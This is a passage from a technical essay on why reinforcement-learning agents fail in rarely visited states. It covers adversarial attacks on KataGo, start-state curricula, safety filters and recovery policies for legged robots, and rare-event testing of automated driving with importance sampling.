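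After iterated training, the final KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had trained against. The separately trained adversary won just 4% of games at 4,096 visits, where the original attack had won 97% against the undefended program. However, the protection was incomplete. The ninth adversary won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits, and it had used only about a quarter as much computation as the defender.

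The adversaries' rings differed in size, location and the stones inside them. These differences hardly affect how a human would defend, but the trained networks did not generalise smoothly from one variation to the next. Adding a few examples of a rare position to the training data therefore does not necessarily teach a network to recognise its other variations.

The vision transformer also lost, so the convolutional design cannot be the only cause. It even lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never played it before. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, but they did not test a program of similar strength trained another way.

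### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Wu says in the Go Magic interview that added examples have corrected KataGo's evaluation of the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because liberties (the empty points next to a group), eyes and neighbouring groups can combine in too many ways for examples to cover them all.

The KataGo project has since uploaded its first transformer networks to the public training run, in August 2026, and its strongest network is now a transformer. Tseng and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that changing the architecture alone removes the weakness. The project rates its networks by playing them against each other, in more than two million games so far, so a high rating does not show that a network can resist an adversary trained to exploit it.

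*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes ResTNet, which alternates transformer layers with convolutional ones. ResTNet raised the win rate in 19×19 Go from 53.6% to 60.9% and handled circular patterns better. A network that recognises circular patterns may still lose to a new adversary, as KataGo did after learning to beat the original one.

KataGo can also lose without any such attack. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one with a two-stone handicap. According to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, Shin had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. The players mostly competed for territory in that game, so it provides little evidence about cyclic groups.

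### Starting episodes from chosen states

When KataGo begins a game from an attack position, it no longer has to reach the position by its own moves. The effect on the state visitation distribution is easy to calculate. Suppose a share ε of training episodes start from a chosen distribution μ and the rest from the ordinary starting states. For a fixed policy, the discounted visitation distribution becomes

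d(s) = (1 − ε) × d_ordinary(s) + ε × d_μ(s)

An episode that starts in s visits it at least once, so d_μ(s) is at least (1 − γ)μ(s). The training data therefore give s a share of at least

ε × (1 − γ) × μ(s)

With ε = 1%, γ = 0.99 and 100 equally likely starting states, each of these states gets at least one in every million visits. If the policy would otherwise reach a state once in a billion steps, training now visits it 1,000 times as often. This minimum stays the same as the policy improves, which also keeps the distribution mismatch coefficient bounded for these states.

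Choosing the states is the harder part. KataGo's developers added positions in which the program had already failed, including some that online players discovered. For the 9×9 network, they used a varied set of positions, including large trees of positions that the main networks had misjudged.

Wu trained a network from a single position, problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, an 18th-century collection of Go problems. One player has a huge group that the opponent could capture on the next move, but capturing it too early loses the wider fight. Wu calls an ordinary Go program "basically hopeless" in this position. About halfway through a week of training, the new network began to find moves that he had not seen in earlier analyses. Training from a well-chosen position can therefore teach a skill that ordinary self-play does not, although a network trained only on that position may forget the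 rest of the game.

A program can also build its own set of starting positions. In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling (2023) modified AlphaZero, the self-play method on which KataGo builds, to start games from an archive of positions saved during training. In Connect Four and 9×9 Go, their version learned more from the same amount of data than standard AlphaZero and beat it in direct play. These results concern playing strength, so they do not show whether an archive protects against a deliberate attack.

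Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025), in *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, choose starting states by how soon the agent fails. Their candidates come from a few expert demonstrations. If an episode from candidate i lasts L steps, in a task with a limit of H steps, the candidate's weight becomes

wᵢ = max[(H − L)/H, δ]

The algorithm then picks starting states in proportion to their weights and adjusts the weights of similar states. With a limit of 500 steps, an episode of 50 steps gives a weight of 0.9 and one of 450 steps gives 0.1. The small constant δ keeps every candidate in use, so if the policy loses competence in a state, a later episode from there ends sooner and the state's weight rises again.

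The method was tested in a simulated maze with a narrow passage between pits of lava. Soft actor-critic, which started only from the usual places, failed to reach the goal within 300,000 steps. The new method started from states in roughly one demonstration and learned faster than the competing methods, even when they had 15 times as much expert data. It also did better from unfamiliar starting positions.

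Another version used fixed weights based on how likely a random policy was to fail from each state. It learned even faster at first, but its performance from unfamiliar positions later declined. A trained policy is likely to fail from different states than a random one, so the weights have to change during training.

The experiment covers only one maze. The candidates come from an expert's successful runs, so they leave out states an expert never enters, such as the moments after a hard push. In a task where success also ends an episode, a designer would have to distinguish quick successes from quick failures.

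### When the environment cannot be reset

A Go program can restart from any position because the board, the player to move and the earlier moves fully describe the game. The earlier moves matter because of the rule against repetition, and KataGo's network also uses them as input. Training on a made-up position without a plausible history could therefore train the network on situations that never arise.

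Many environments do not allow such restarts. An engineer can lay a robot on its side but cannot easily start it halfway through a fall at full speed. A hospital cannot return a patient to an earlier condition, and a company cannot make a customer forget a conversation. A simulator may help, but only as far as it reproduces the situation accurately.

Without restarts, a trainer can have another policy, the guide, lead the agent to a difficult state and then hand over control. Mehra and colleagues tested a method like this as a comparison, with the handover point moving back towards the ordinary start during training. The agent became less robust because the schedule never returned to states the agent might have forgotten. The method is also limited to states the guide can reach safely. In games, the opponent can act as the guide.

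### Training against past opponents

Self-play can also make a program forget how to beat a strategy. Suppose strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. When the current version stops using A, the copy it plays against stops too, so neither practices against A any more. Interference can then erode what they learned about beating it. The sumo wrestlers described earlier illustrate the problem, since some lost to their own earlier versions.

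OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against past versions, according to Berner, Brockman and colleagues in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained against a larger pool of opponents, which its developers called a league. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that the main agents played 35% of their games against the current version and 50% against past players from the whole league, with more games against those that were hard to beat. The remaining 15% were against earlier main agents that the current one could no longer beat and against past "exploiters", agents trained to find the main agents' weaknesses.

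How a program chooses opponents from the pool matters more as the pool grows. If it plays 20% of its games against opponents chosen at random from 1,000 past versions, and only one of them uses a certain strategy, that strategy appears in 0.02% of games. The program can instead weight each opponent by the square of its chance of losing to that opponent. An opponent that beats it half the time then has a weight of 0.25, compared with 0.01 for one that beats it a tenth of the time. If the program starts to forget how to beat an old strategy, it will meet that strategy more often.

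The Go experiments support keeping old opponents' data. In the iterated training by Tseng and colleagues, KataGo continued to beat adversaries from all earlier rounds at 16 or more visits, which they attribute to a training window large enough to contain games from every round. But training against past opponents can preserve only responses to strategies that some earlier version used. If no version of KataGo attacked a cyclic group correctly, a pool of its past versions would not have revealed the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider populations of varied strategies promising for Go but did not test them.

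### Searching for failures during training

AlphaStar's exploiters and the Go adversaries both search for states in which the current policy fails. The amount of computation this search needs limits its use as a defence. In the iterated training, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

Searches that need less compute may help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for a varied set of situations in which an agent fails. MADRID works with any agent architecture, without training an adversary or computing gradients. A related method, MAESTRO, chooses environments and opponents together during training, because an opponent may be dangerous only in certain environments.

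In games that are not purely competitive, an adversary can lower the other player's score by ruining the game for both. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested agents in a coin-collecting game. An ordinary adversary reduced every agent's reward to zero by refusing to collect any coins, which revealed nothing about the agents' mistakes. The paper's method finds adversaries that do not sabotage themselves. Agents trained with it scored well against two such attacks, one of a type they may not have met in training.

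## A walking robot with a learned failure predictor

A push or a patch of uneven ground can put a walking robot in a state that its policy has stopped visiting, even without an opponent searching for its weaknesses. A safety filter can help if it predicts a fall early enough to correct the robot's actions. However, the predictor is also learned, and its training data contain fewer falls as the policy improves. Ju, Peters and Arenz argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* that a predictor trained on one mixed buffer can therefore forget kinds of failure it once recognised. They built one that keeps training on old falls and tested it on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot whose walking policy they trained with PPO.

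### Predicting a fall half a second ahead

The predictor, called a safety critic, estimates whether the robot will stay up for the next H steps. After each run, the algorithm labels a state 1 if no fall or other terminal event followed within H steps, and 0 if one did. The paper's text recommends H = 25, or half a second, but its list of settings gives 5. In training, an unsafe state n steps before the fall gets a weight of 0.95ⁿ, because it is less certain that earlier states led to the fall. The weight is 0.77 at five steps before the fall and 0.28 at 25.

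Safe and unsafe examples go into separate buffers, and every training batch takes 20% of its examples from the safe buffer and 80% from the unsafe one, however rare falls become. The fear model of Lipton and colleagues was trained the same way but with equal shares. Like that model, the predictor overestimates the risk when danger is rare.

Old labels can become wrong because they record how an earlier policy performed. If the current policy can recover from a state labelled unsafe, the filter will be too cautious there. A state may also still be labelled safe after the policy has lost the skill that kept the robot upright there, which is more dangerous.

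To allow for uncertainty, Ju and colleagues train five networks from different random weights and average the two lowest safety scores. If the scores are 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the filter uses 0.6 instead of the mean of 0.79. This helps where the networks' scores differ, but all five learn from the same few falls, so they can also all be wrong in the same way.

### Changing the action as little as possible

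Let h(t) be the safety score at step t, where a higher score means the robot is more likely to stay up. The filter requires

h(t+1) − h(t) + 0.5 × [h(t) − m] ≥ 0, with m = 0.5

The first two terms give the change in the score from one step to the next. The third limits how much the score may fall, based on how far it is above the safety margin m. From a score of 0.9, the next score may be no lower than 0.7. At 0.5 the score may not fall at all, and from 0.3 it must rise to at least 0.4. The score can therefore approach the margin only gradually, and must rise back toward it after dropping below. The condition comes from control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep a system inside a safe set of states.

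If the policy's proposed action u₀ would break this condition, the filter looks for the smallest change that satisfies it. It treats the effect of the action on the score as linear, which turns the condition into a·u ≥ c. The vector a gives the change in the score for a small change in each joint command, and c is the level that the action has to reach. The corrected action is

u = u₀ + a × (c − a·u₀) / (‖a‖² + σ²/1000)

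Here c − a·u₀ is the shortfall, and σ is the spread of the five networks' predictions. The formula without σ would give the shortest step that satisfies the linear condition, and including σ shortens that step when the networks disagree. If σ is 0.3, the reduction is only about 1% when the length of a is 0.1, but almost half when the length is 0.01 and the score hardly responds to the action. The filter is therefore weakest where the networks disagree and changing the action has little effect on the score, which may well happen in unfamiliar states.

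The linear approximation is accurate only for small corrections. Ju and colleagues therefore keep the filter on during training and penalize the distance between the policy's action and the corrected one. The policy then learns to propose actions that need little correction.

### Noise, pushes and rough ground

Ju and colleagues compared their method with plain PPO, trained under randomised physical conditions, and with PPO plus a learned filter that looks only one step ahead. They tested each on flat and uneven ground, adding either large random errors to the actions or pushes twice as strong as in training. The paper reports success rates only as curves. Under action noise, plain PPO's success rate collapsed even when the errors were infrequent. Both filters kept success much higher. The new one did best, and its advantage over plain PPO was larger on uneven ground. Under pushes, success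 fell more gradually for all three methods, and their ranking was the same.

With a horizon of H = 1, the filter often reacted too late to strong disturbances. With H = 50, the predictor was harder to train and too cautious in unfamiliar conditions, which lowered returns and sometimes the success rate. H = 25 gave the best or nearly the best success rates in most conditions.

A separate test compared the predictor with the one from SafeFall, a 2025 system for humanoid robots, during pushes.

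| Measure | New predictor, flat | SafeFall, flat | New predictor, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes classified as safe | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes classified as unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Average warning before failure | 0.60 s | 0.24 s | 0.50 s | 0.34 s |

The new predictor gave earlier warnings and missed fewer failures, but raised more false alarms. The error rates may be unreliable because they don't match the accuracy the paper reports on flat ground. Error rates of 8.0% and 7.4% would imply an accuracy of about 92%, but the paper reports 62%. Even if the error rates are correct, the predictor missed more than one in six unsafe episodes on uneven ground.

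The paper gives reasons why separate buffers should help, but none of these experiments isolates their effect. The paper varies the horizon and the predictor's inputs, and the comparison with SafeFall changes several parts of the predictor at once. A direct test would train the same predictor on a single mixed buffer and compare both versions on early failures that neither had seen in training.

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) provides some indirect evidence from cart-pole agents trained alongside a physics-based controller that took over near danger. One agent stored the controller's recoveries in a separate buffer, while another kept everything in a single buffer. After training, the first was much safer in states close to the limits. But the experiment trained policies, not a failure predictor, and it changed the sampling rule as well as the buffers.

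That rule makes the share of recovery examples in each batch equal to

ρ₁V(s) + ρ₂, up to a maximum of 1

V(s) is 0 at the target position and reaches 1 near the safety limits. In the paper's illustration, ρ₁ is 1 and ρ₂ is 0, so the agent practises recoveries most when it is in danger. An agent that has learned to stay near its target would then hardly practise them. Setting ρ₂ above zero guarantees a minimum share of recovery practice, as the fixed ratio does for the walking robot's predictor.

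### A simple controller as a fallback

The controller in Real-DRL follows an older engineering design, the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts as a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which controller is active. The safe controller relies on a physical model, so it does not need examples of rare failures and further training cannot degrade it.

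In Mao and colleagues' version, the safe controller takes over when the robot reaches the edge of an inner region, which leaves room before the real safety limits. The controller updates its physical model from the latest sensor readings and calculates commands that return the robot to the inner region. Mao and colleagues prove these commands are safe as long as the difference between the model and the real robot stays below a fixed bound. Unexpected ice could push the difference above that bound, so they added a mechanism that estimates the difference and compensates for it.

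The test used a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross uneven ground with icy patches. With the full system, the robot reached all four waypoints in 45 seconds without a fall or collision. The safe controller alone also succeeded but took 56 seconds. Two earlier fallback designs failed, one because the robot fell and the other because it hit an obstacle. The comparison gives only one outcome per method, so it does not establish how often any of them would fail.

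### A separate policy for recovery

A simple controller may be unable to produce the quick turns and jumps a robot needs after a hard push. In *SAC-Loco*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second policy just for recovery. They first ran the ordinary walking policy under random pushes and stored the states from the 150 time steps before each failure. The recovery policy then started some of its training episodes from these states, which the walking policy seldom reaches.

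Next, they ran the finished recovery policy from every stored state and recorded whether it saved the robot. A third network learned to predict the result, and during use the recovery policy takes over when the predicted chance of success falls below 0.9. This network estimates whether the robot can still recover, while the safety critic of Ju and colleagues estimates whether the robot will stay up. The third network also trains after both policies are complete, so its examples of danger do not become rarer as a policy improves.

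The table shows the share of simulated pushes that the robot withstood.

| Version | Pushes up to 300 N | Pushes of 300–600 N |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.71% | 90.77% |
| Recovery policy trained without the stored states | 99.36% | 85.21% |
| Switching by a fixed rule | 99.42% | 68.38% |

The fixed rule switched policies whenever the robot's body tipped faster than one radian per second. The three versions differ by less than half a percentage point under moderate pushes, so a test with only moderate pushes would have missed most of the benefit. The stored failures come from pushes that the designers chose to simulate, so the recovery policy may be unprepared for failures with other causes.

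### Switching the training objective

A filter or recovery policy intervenes while the robot is moving. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, instead change what the policy learns from its next update. Their algorithm records a safety cost for each episode and divides it by the permitted limit, counting anything above the limit as 1. It then compares the recent costs with a reference distribution that represents acceptable behaviour, and calculates

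U = R + λD

R is the risk under the reference distribution, D measures how far the recent costs depart from it, and λ sets how cautious the test is. D increases when more episodes exceed the limit or fewer have zero cost than the reference allows. For the costs in between, D uses the kernelised Stein discrepancy, which compares a sample with the shape of a known distribution without estimating the sample's own distribution. If U is within the risk budget, the next update raises the reward. Otherwise, the update only reduces the cost.

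In PointGoal1, a simulated robot has to reach targets while avoiding hazards. Late in training, SteinGate met the cost limit in 98.7% of episodes, compared with 25.8% for constrained policy optimisation, which limits only the average cost. A method that directly models extreme costs met the limit in 98.8% of episodes, but its average return in those episodes was 3.68, compared with 9.77 for SteinGate.

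The switch depends on costs that the current policy has recently produced. SteinGate can therefore respond when the tail of observed costs worsens, but not when the policy has lost a skill that recent episodes did not require. It also caps every cost at the limit, so it cannot distinguish a slight violation from a catastrophe.

### Protection reduces practice

The main weakness of the walking robot's filter is its reliance on another learned model, which has few examples of the states where its predictions matter most. Preventing falls also reduces the number of new examples. If an unprotected policy would fall once in 1,000 episodes and the filter prevents 95% of these falls, the predictor gets a new example only once in 20,000 episodes. Episodes in which the filter prevents a fall also receive the label "safe", so the predictor may learn that a state is harmless when the filter's correction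 kept the robot up. Old falls in the unsafe buffer counteract this, but only for the kinds of failure they represent. As with the Blocker in Road Runner, the policy may reach states where the predictor is wrong.

The policy also gets less practice. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained agents behind several kinds of filter and then tested them with the filter on and off. In a two-dimensional spacecraft docking task, one group of PPO agents succeeded in 92% of trials with the filter and 34% without it. Agents trained with a penalty for each intervention succeeded in 73% with the filter and 46% without it. In the three-dimensional version, agents trained with the penalty did about equally well with or without the filter, and pendulum agents did not come to depend on it. Dependence on the filter varied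 even between training runs with the same settings. These agents may never have learned to act safely alone, so the drop alone is not evidence of forgetting.

Dependence on the filter matters less if the filter always stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a filter need not lower the best performance an agent can eventually reach. The proof assumes a filter that never lets the agent leave the safe set, which a learned predictor cannot guarantee.

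Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, make the division of labour explicit. Their walking policy acts inside a safe region, and a fixed recovery policy takes over outside it. The policy gradient is

∇J = E[return × Σ 1(sₜ is in the safe region) × ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

The factor 1(…) is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, so the algorithm does not credit the walking policy for the recovery policy's actions. On three simulated robots, this system had 21 to 255 times fewer falls during training than PPO. Outside the safe region, the walking policy learns only by imitating successful recoveries. Daneshmand and colleagues assume that the recovery policy remains active after training. On one robot, 8.7% of the recovery policy's interventions ended in a fall.

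A failure predictor can also be used to give a policy more practice. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) train a predictor to estimate the future safety cost from each state. They use the average of its worst predicted outcomes to choose the terrain and disturbances for later simulated episodes. They also give extra weight to terrain levels that have not appeared for a while, which helps keep them from being neglected. The predictor does not correct actions, and the robot does not need it after training.

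Tests on a real ANYmal-D robot compared this method with one that chooses terrain by how quickly the policy is improving. Each method produced three policies, and each policy crossed a 25-centimetre-high step 100 times. The robot's lower legs hit the step in 10.7% of crossings with this method and 29.0% with the other. However, its feet scuffed the step about twice as often with this method, 29.0 times per 100 crossings compared with 14.3. The safety cost counted contacts with the thighs and lower legs but not with the feet, so scuffs did not lead the predictor to send the policy back for more practice.

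## Automated driving: training and testing on events that ordinary driving rarely contains

A car on a public road meets its most dangerous situations by chance, and very seldom. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the average crash rate for drivers in the United States as about 1.9 per million miles. At 30 miles an hour and ten control decisions a second, that is one crash in about 630 million decisions. Crashes are more frequent in difficult places. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) quotes a rate of up to one per 24,800 kilometres (15,400 miles) for San Francisco. Even there, almost every mile is uneventful, so it does little to train a car to avoid crashes or to show that it can.

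### Why rare events are hard to learn from

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe this problem as the curse of rarity, in which the events of interest are so improbable that most of the available data contain very little information about them. Their mathematical argument concerns noise in the gradient, which a learning algorithm estimates by averaging over a batch of samples. Suppose a share p of the samples comes from critical events and the gradients from all other samples average out to zero. Replacing those other gradients with zeros removes their noise without changing the expected estimate. If squared gradients are also equally large on average in both groups, the variance of the estimate falls by a factor of at least 1/p.

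A small example meets both conditions. Every ordinary sample has a gradient of +1 or −1 with equal probability, every critical sample has a gradient of +1, and the probability p of a critical sample is one in a million. The true average gradient is therefore 0.000001. To estimate it with a standard error of 10%, the algorithm needs 100/p² samples, or 100 trillion. With the ordinary gradients set to zero, it needs 100/p, or 100 million.

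In this example, the noise in the plain estimate stays the same as p falls, while the signal shrinks. Liu and Feng instead describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, which they define as −log₁₀ p. An earlier version of the article, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), also describes the problem as a falling signal-to-noise ratio, which fits the example better. Discarding ordinary data removes noise, but the algorithm in the example still has to collect 100 million samples to get 100 critical ones.

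Critical events also become rarer as a car becomes safer. In the 2022 version, Liu and Feng argue that the critical data must include near misses as well as crashes, so that the algorithm can compare what led to a crash with what prevented one. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that near misses also reduce the variance of risk estimates without requiring more crash data.

### What a clean test record proves

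Suppose a car completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A developer therefore needs about 1.6 million miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less often than the average American driver. Deaths are much rarer, at about one per 100 million miles for human drivers according to Liu and Feng, so the same test for deaths requires 300 million miles without one. If a single failure occurs in n miles, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n.

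The formula assumes independent trials, but repeated trips along the same road in good weather are closer to one trial than to many. It also applies to only one version of the policy. Since interference can change behaviour in rare situations, miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

Estimating a failure rate takes more trials than bounding it. For n trials with failure probability p, the standard error divided by the rate is about 1/√(np). If the rate is one in a million, a standard error of 10% of the rate requires 100 million trials, with about 100 failures. A 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 10% requires about 384 million trials.

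The developer must also decide what counts as a failure. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck. The paper avoids defining correct driving by estimating how often a continuous measure of safety falls below a threshold in standard traffic. Its main measure is the minimum time to collision. Unlike a count of crashes, a continuous measure also distinguishes a narrow escape from an ordinary trip.

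### Importance sampling and its blind spots

A tester can reduce the number of trials by making dangerous situations more common and then correcting for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. The importance sampling estimate of the crash rate is

(1/n) × Σ 1(crash in test i) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The factor 1(…) is 1 if the test ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. If the tester makes a situation 1,000 times as common, each test of it counts for a thousandth as much, so the average is correct for any q that gives some probability to every situation in which the car can crash.

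Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the car crashes on 1% of those trips and on no others. Its crash rate is then one in a million trips. If the tester stages a cut-in on half of all test trips, the car crashes in one test out of 200, and each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Estimating the crash rate with an error of 10% then takes about 20,000 tests instead of 100 million.

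Now suppose the car has a second weakness that the tester does not know about. On one trip in 100,000, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and the car hits them in 10% of these cases. This adds another one in a million, so the true rate is two in a million. If the staged tests never include the pedestrian, the estimate settles at half the true rate, and running more tests only makes that wrong figure look more precise.

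A very small q can be almost as misleading as a q of zero. If the pedestrian appears in the tests 100 times less often than in real traffic, the formula is still correct on average. But 20,000 tests have only about a 0.02% chance of including such a crash, so nearly every evaluation gives an estimate of one in a million. When the tests do include one, the crash has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 2,500 times the true rate. Drawing half the trips from ordinary traffic would keep every weight at or below 2, but 20,000 tests would still probably miss the pedestrian.

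### Traffic that learns when to cut in

Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find a good q. They trained the surrounding traffic and kept the tested car's policy fixed. The surrounding vehicles normally follow a model of recorded human driving, but at critical moments a network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle will make an adversarial manoeuvre, such as a sudden lane change.

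The weight of a test is the product of P/q over all its steps. At steps where the traffic follows the human model, the factor is 1. If a vehicle makes a manoeuvre that humans choose once in 10,000 times (P = 0.0001) and the network chooses once in ten (q = 0.1), the factor is 0.001. Altering only a few steps keeps the weights from varying too widely over a long trip.

The network initially had too little information to learn from, because crashes are rare even in its training data. The researchers solved this with dense deep reinforcement learning, which removes uncritical states from the training data and links each critical state directly to the next one. The reward at the end of an episode then reaches earlier decisions in fewer steps. A state is uncritical if the choice of action there does not affect the expected outcome, so every action has an advantage of zero. In practice, the researchers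 treat a state as critical if they estimate that the tested car could crash within about a second.

To test this idea separately, researchers trained the eight nearest vehicles to cause as many crashes as possible. Keeping only the data from critical states removed 99.3% of the steps and 80.5% of complete episodes. PPO made no progress with the full data but learned to cause crashes with the reduced data.

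The next table shows how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
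| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The first figure matches the usual formula. A 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30% requires about 30 crashes, which would take about 190 million tests at the measured rate of 0.158 crashes per million tests.

The speed-ups do not include the computation used to train the traffic on 500 processor cores. On the test tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles that followed a simplified traffic model. The car received their positions by radio, so these tests could not reveal mistakes in recognising vehicles from camera images. The estimates are unbiased only with respect to the traffic model, which covers the movements of other vehicles on different road layouts but not, for instance, the weather.

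One of the experiments shows how a learned q can go wrong. The network's reward is

−1(crash) × W_π × W_b

W_π is the test's weight under the policy in training, and W_b is its weight under the policy that generates the data. The reward is always negative or zero, and crashes with large weights incur the largest penalties. This reward is meant to make the traffic cause crashes that give a precise estimate. But when the policy in training also generated the data, the traffic could avoid penalties by no longer producing crashes that were hard to evaluate. More training episodes ended in crashes, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues solved this with off-policy learning. A fixed policy, which tries an adversarial manoeuvre with a probability of 1%, generates all the training data and keeps producing crashes that the learned policy might avoid.

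### Finding failures with the help of earlier agents

To find dangerous situations, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a network to predict an agent's chance of failure, using episodes recorded during the agent's training. The network's inputs included the starting conditions, how far training had progressed and how much exploration noise the agent was using. Weaker versions of the agent fail more often, so they provide many more examples of failure than the final agent.

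To search for a failure, the method draws 1,000 or 10,000 random starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. To estimate the failure rate, it uses importance sampling, choosing each start with probability proportional to P × √f, where P is the start's probability in ordinary testing and f is its predicted chance of failure. The square root is the best choice if f is accurate and the same start can lead to different outcomes. Relative to ordinary testing, a start with a 1% predicted risk then appears ten times as often as one with a 0.01% predicted risk.

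The tests used a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. The table shows how many episodes were needed. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents.

| Task | Racing car, random tests | Racing car, with predictor | Humanoid, random tests | Humanoid, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

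The search was 27 times faster for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid, including the time to train the predictor. By the 3/n rule, random testing needs about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall at least once, while training it took fewer than 300,000.

A simpler method replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. It often worked much better than random testing, but one humanoid agent had learned to handle every recorded case and still failed from other starting conditions.

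The predictor has a similar weakness, because it helps only if the final agent fails in roughly the same situations as its predecessors. An agent that has forgotten a skill may fail where earlier versions succeeded. The predictor then rates these situations as safe, so the search focuses on others. The estimated failure rate will usually be too low, for the same reason as with the pedestrian. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing, but those tests are unlikely to find a very rare failure. An evaluator could also start the final agent in difficult situations that saved versions handled well, as in the NetHack study.

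Reliability did not improve steadily during training. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent and found that the last was not among the most reliable. In random tests, 36 versions never failed, so those tests could not rank them. Using the predictor, the researchers found a version more than three times as reliable. The variation could mean that the policy repeatedly lost and regained competence in rare states. However, some of it is chance, because the researchers measured each version's reliability over 160,000 episodes, in which a good version fails only once or twice.

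### Training the driver

Feng and colleagues left the training of the car itself to future work. Their method does not transfer directly, because the adversarial traffic learns nothing about causing crashes from ordinary states, whereas the car must learn most of its skills there, such as keeping its lane and yielding. Testers need importance weights to recover the real crash rate, but in training, full weights would cancel the extra emphasis on rare events, as they do in replay. Developers therefore usually omit the weights and train the car in traffic that is more dangerous than real traffic. This can make the car brake too often or drive too slowly, so developers also need to measure how it performs in ordinary driving.

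A driving policy trained only on ordinary data can perform poorly in difficult situations. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022) found that a planner trained on an unbiased sample of driving did poorly on hard scenes because easy ones dominated the data. According to *RoG-DAgger* (2026), a widely used driving model got into near-collisions when it drove by itself, but its training data lacked them.

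Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, measured both kinds of driving. Their simulated car learned by off-policy reinforcement learning from 382 recorded traffic scenes, each nine seconds long. A generator created conflicts by changing another vehicle's path. Generators that only maximise collisions often produce crashes that no driver could avoid. If every action ends in a crash, the car cannot learn which action is better and may become too cautious. Mei and colleagues therefore trained the generator to favour conflicts that a rule-based expert could resolve, which reduced unsolvable scenes from 606 to 20.

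They then tested the car in 98 other scenes, with and without an added conflict.

| Training scenes | How the algorithm chose them | Crash rate, ordinary traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | At random | 18.65% | 40.31% |
| With generated conflicts | At random | 15.95% | 35.77% |
| With solvable conflicts | At random | 14.79% | 33.27% |
| With solvable conflicts | By a fixed difficulty score | 14.70% | 35.50% |
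| With solvable conflicts | By predicted failure | 11.80% | 31.37% |

Training on rare events therefore improved ordinary driving too. In ordinary traffic, the car also completed 79.3% of its route, compared with 73.7%, so it did not avoid crashes just by standing still. But the crash rates remain high, and with 98 test scenes a single crash changes the rate by about one percentage point. The expert also knew the exact future positions of all other vehicles, so a car that has to predict those positions may be unable to resolve some of the conflicts labelled "solvable".

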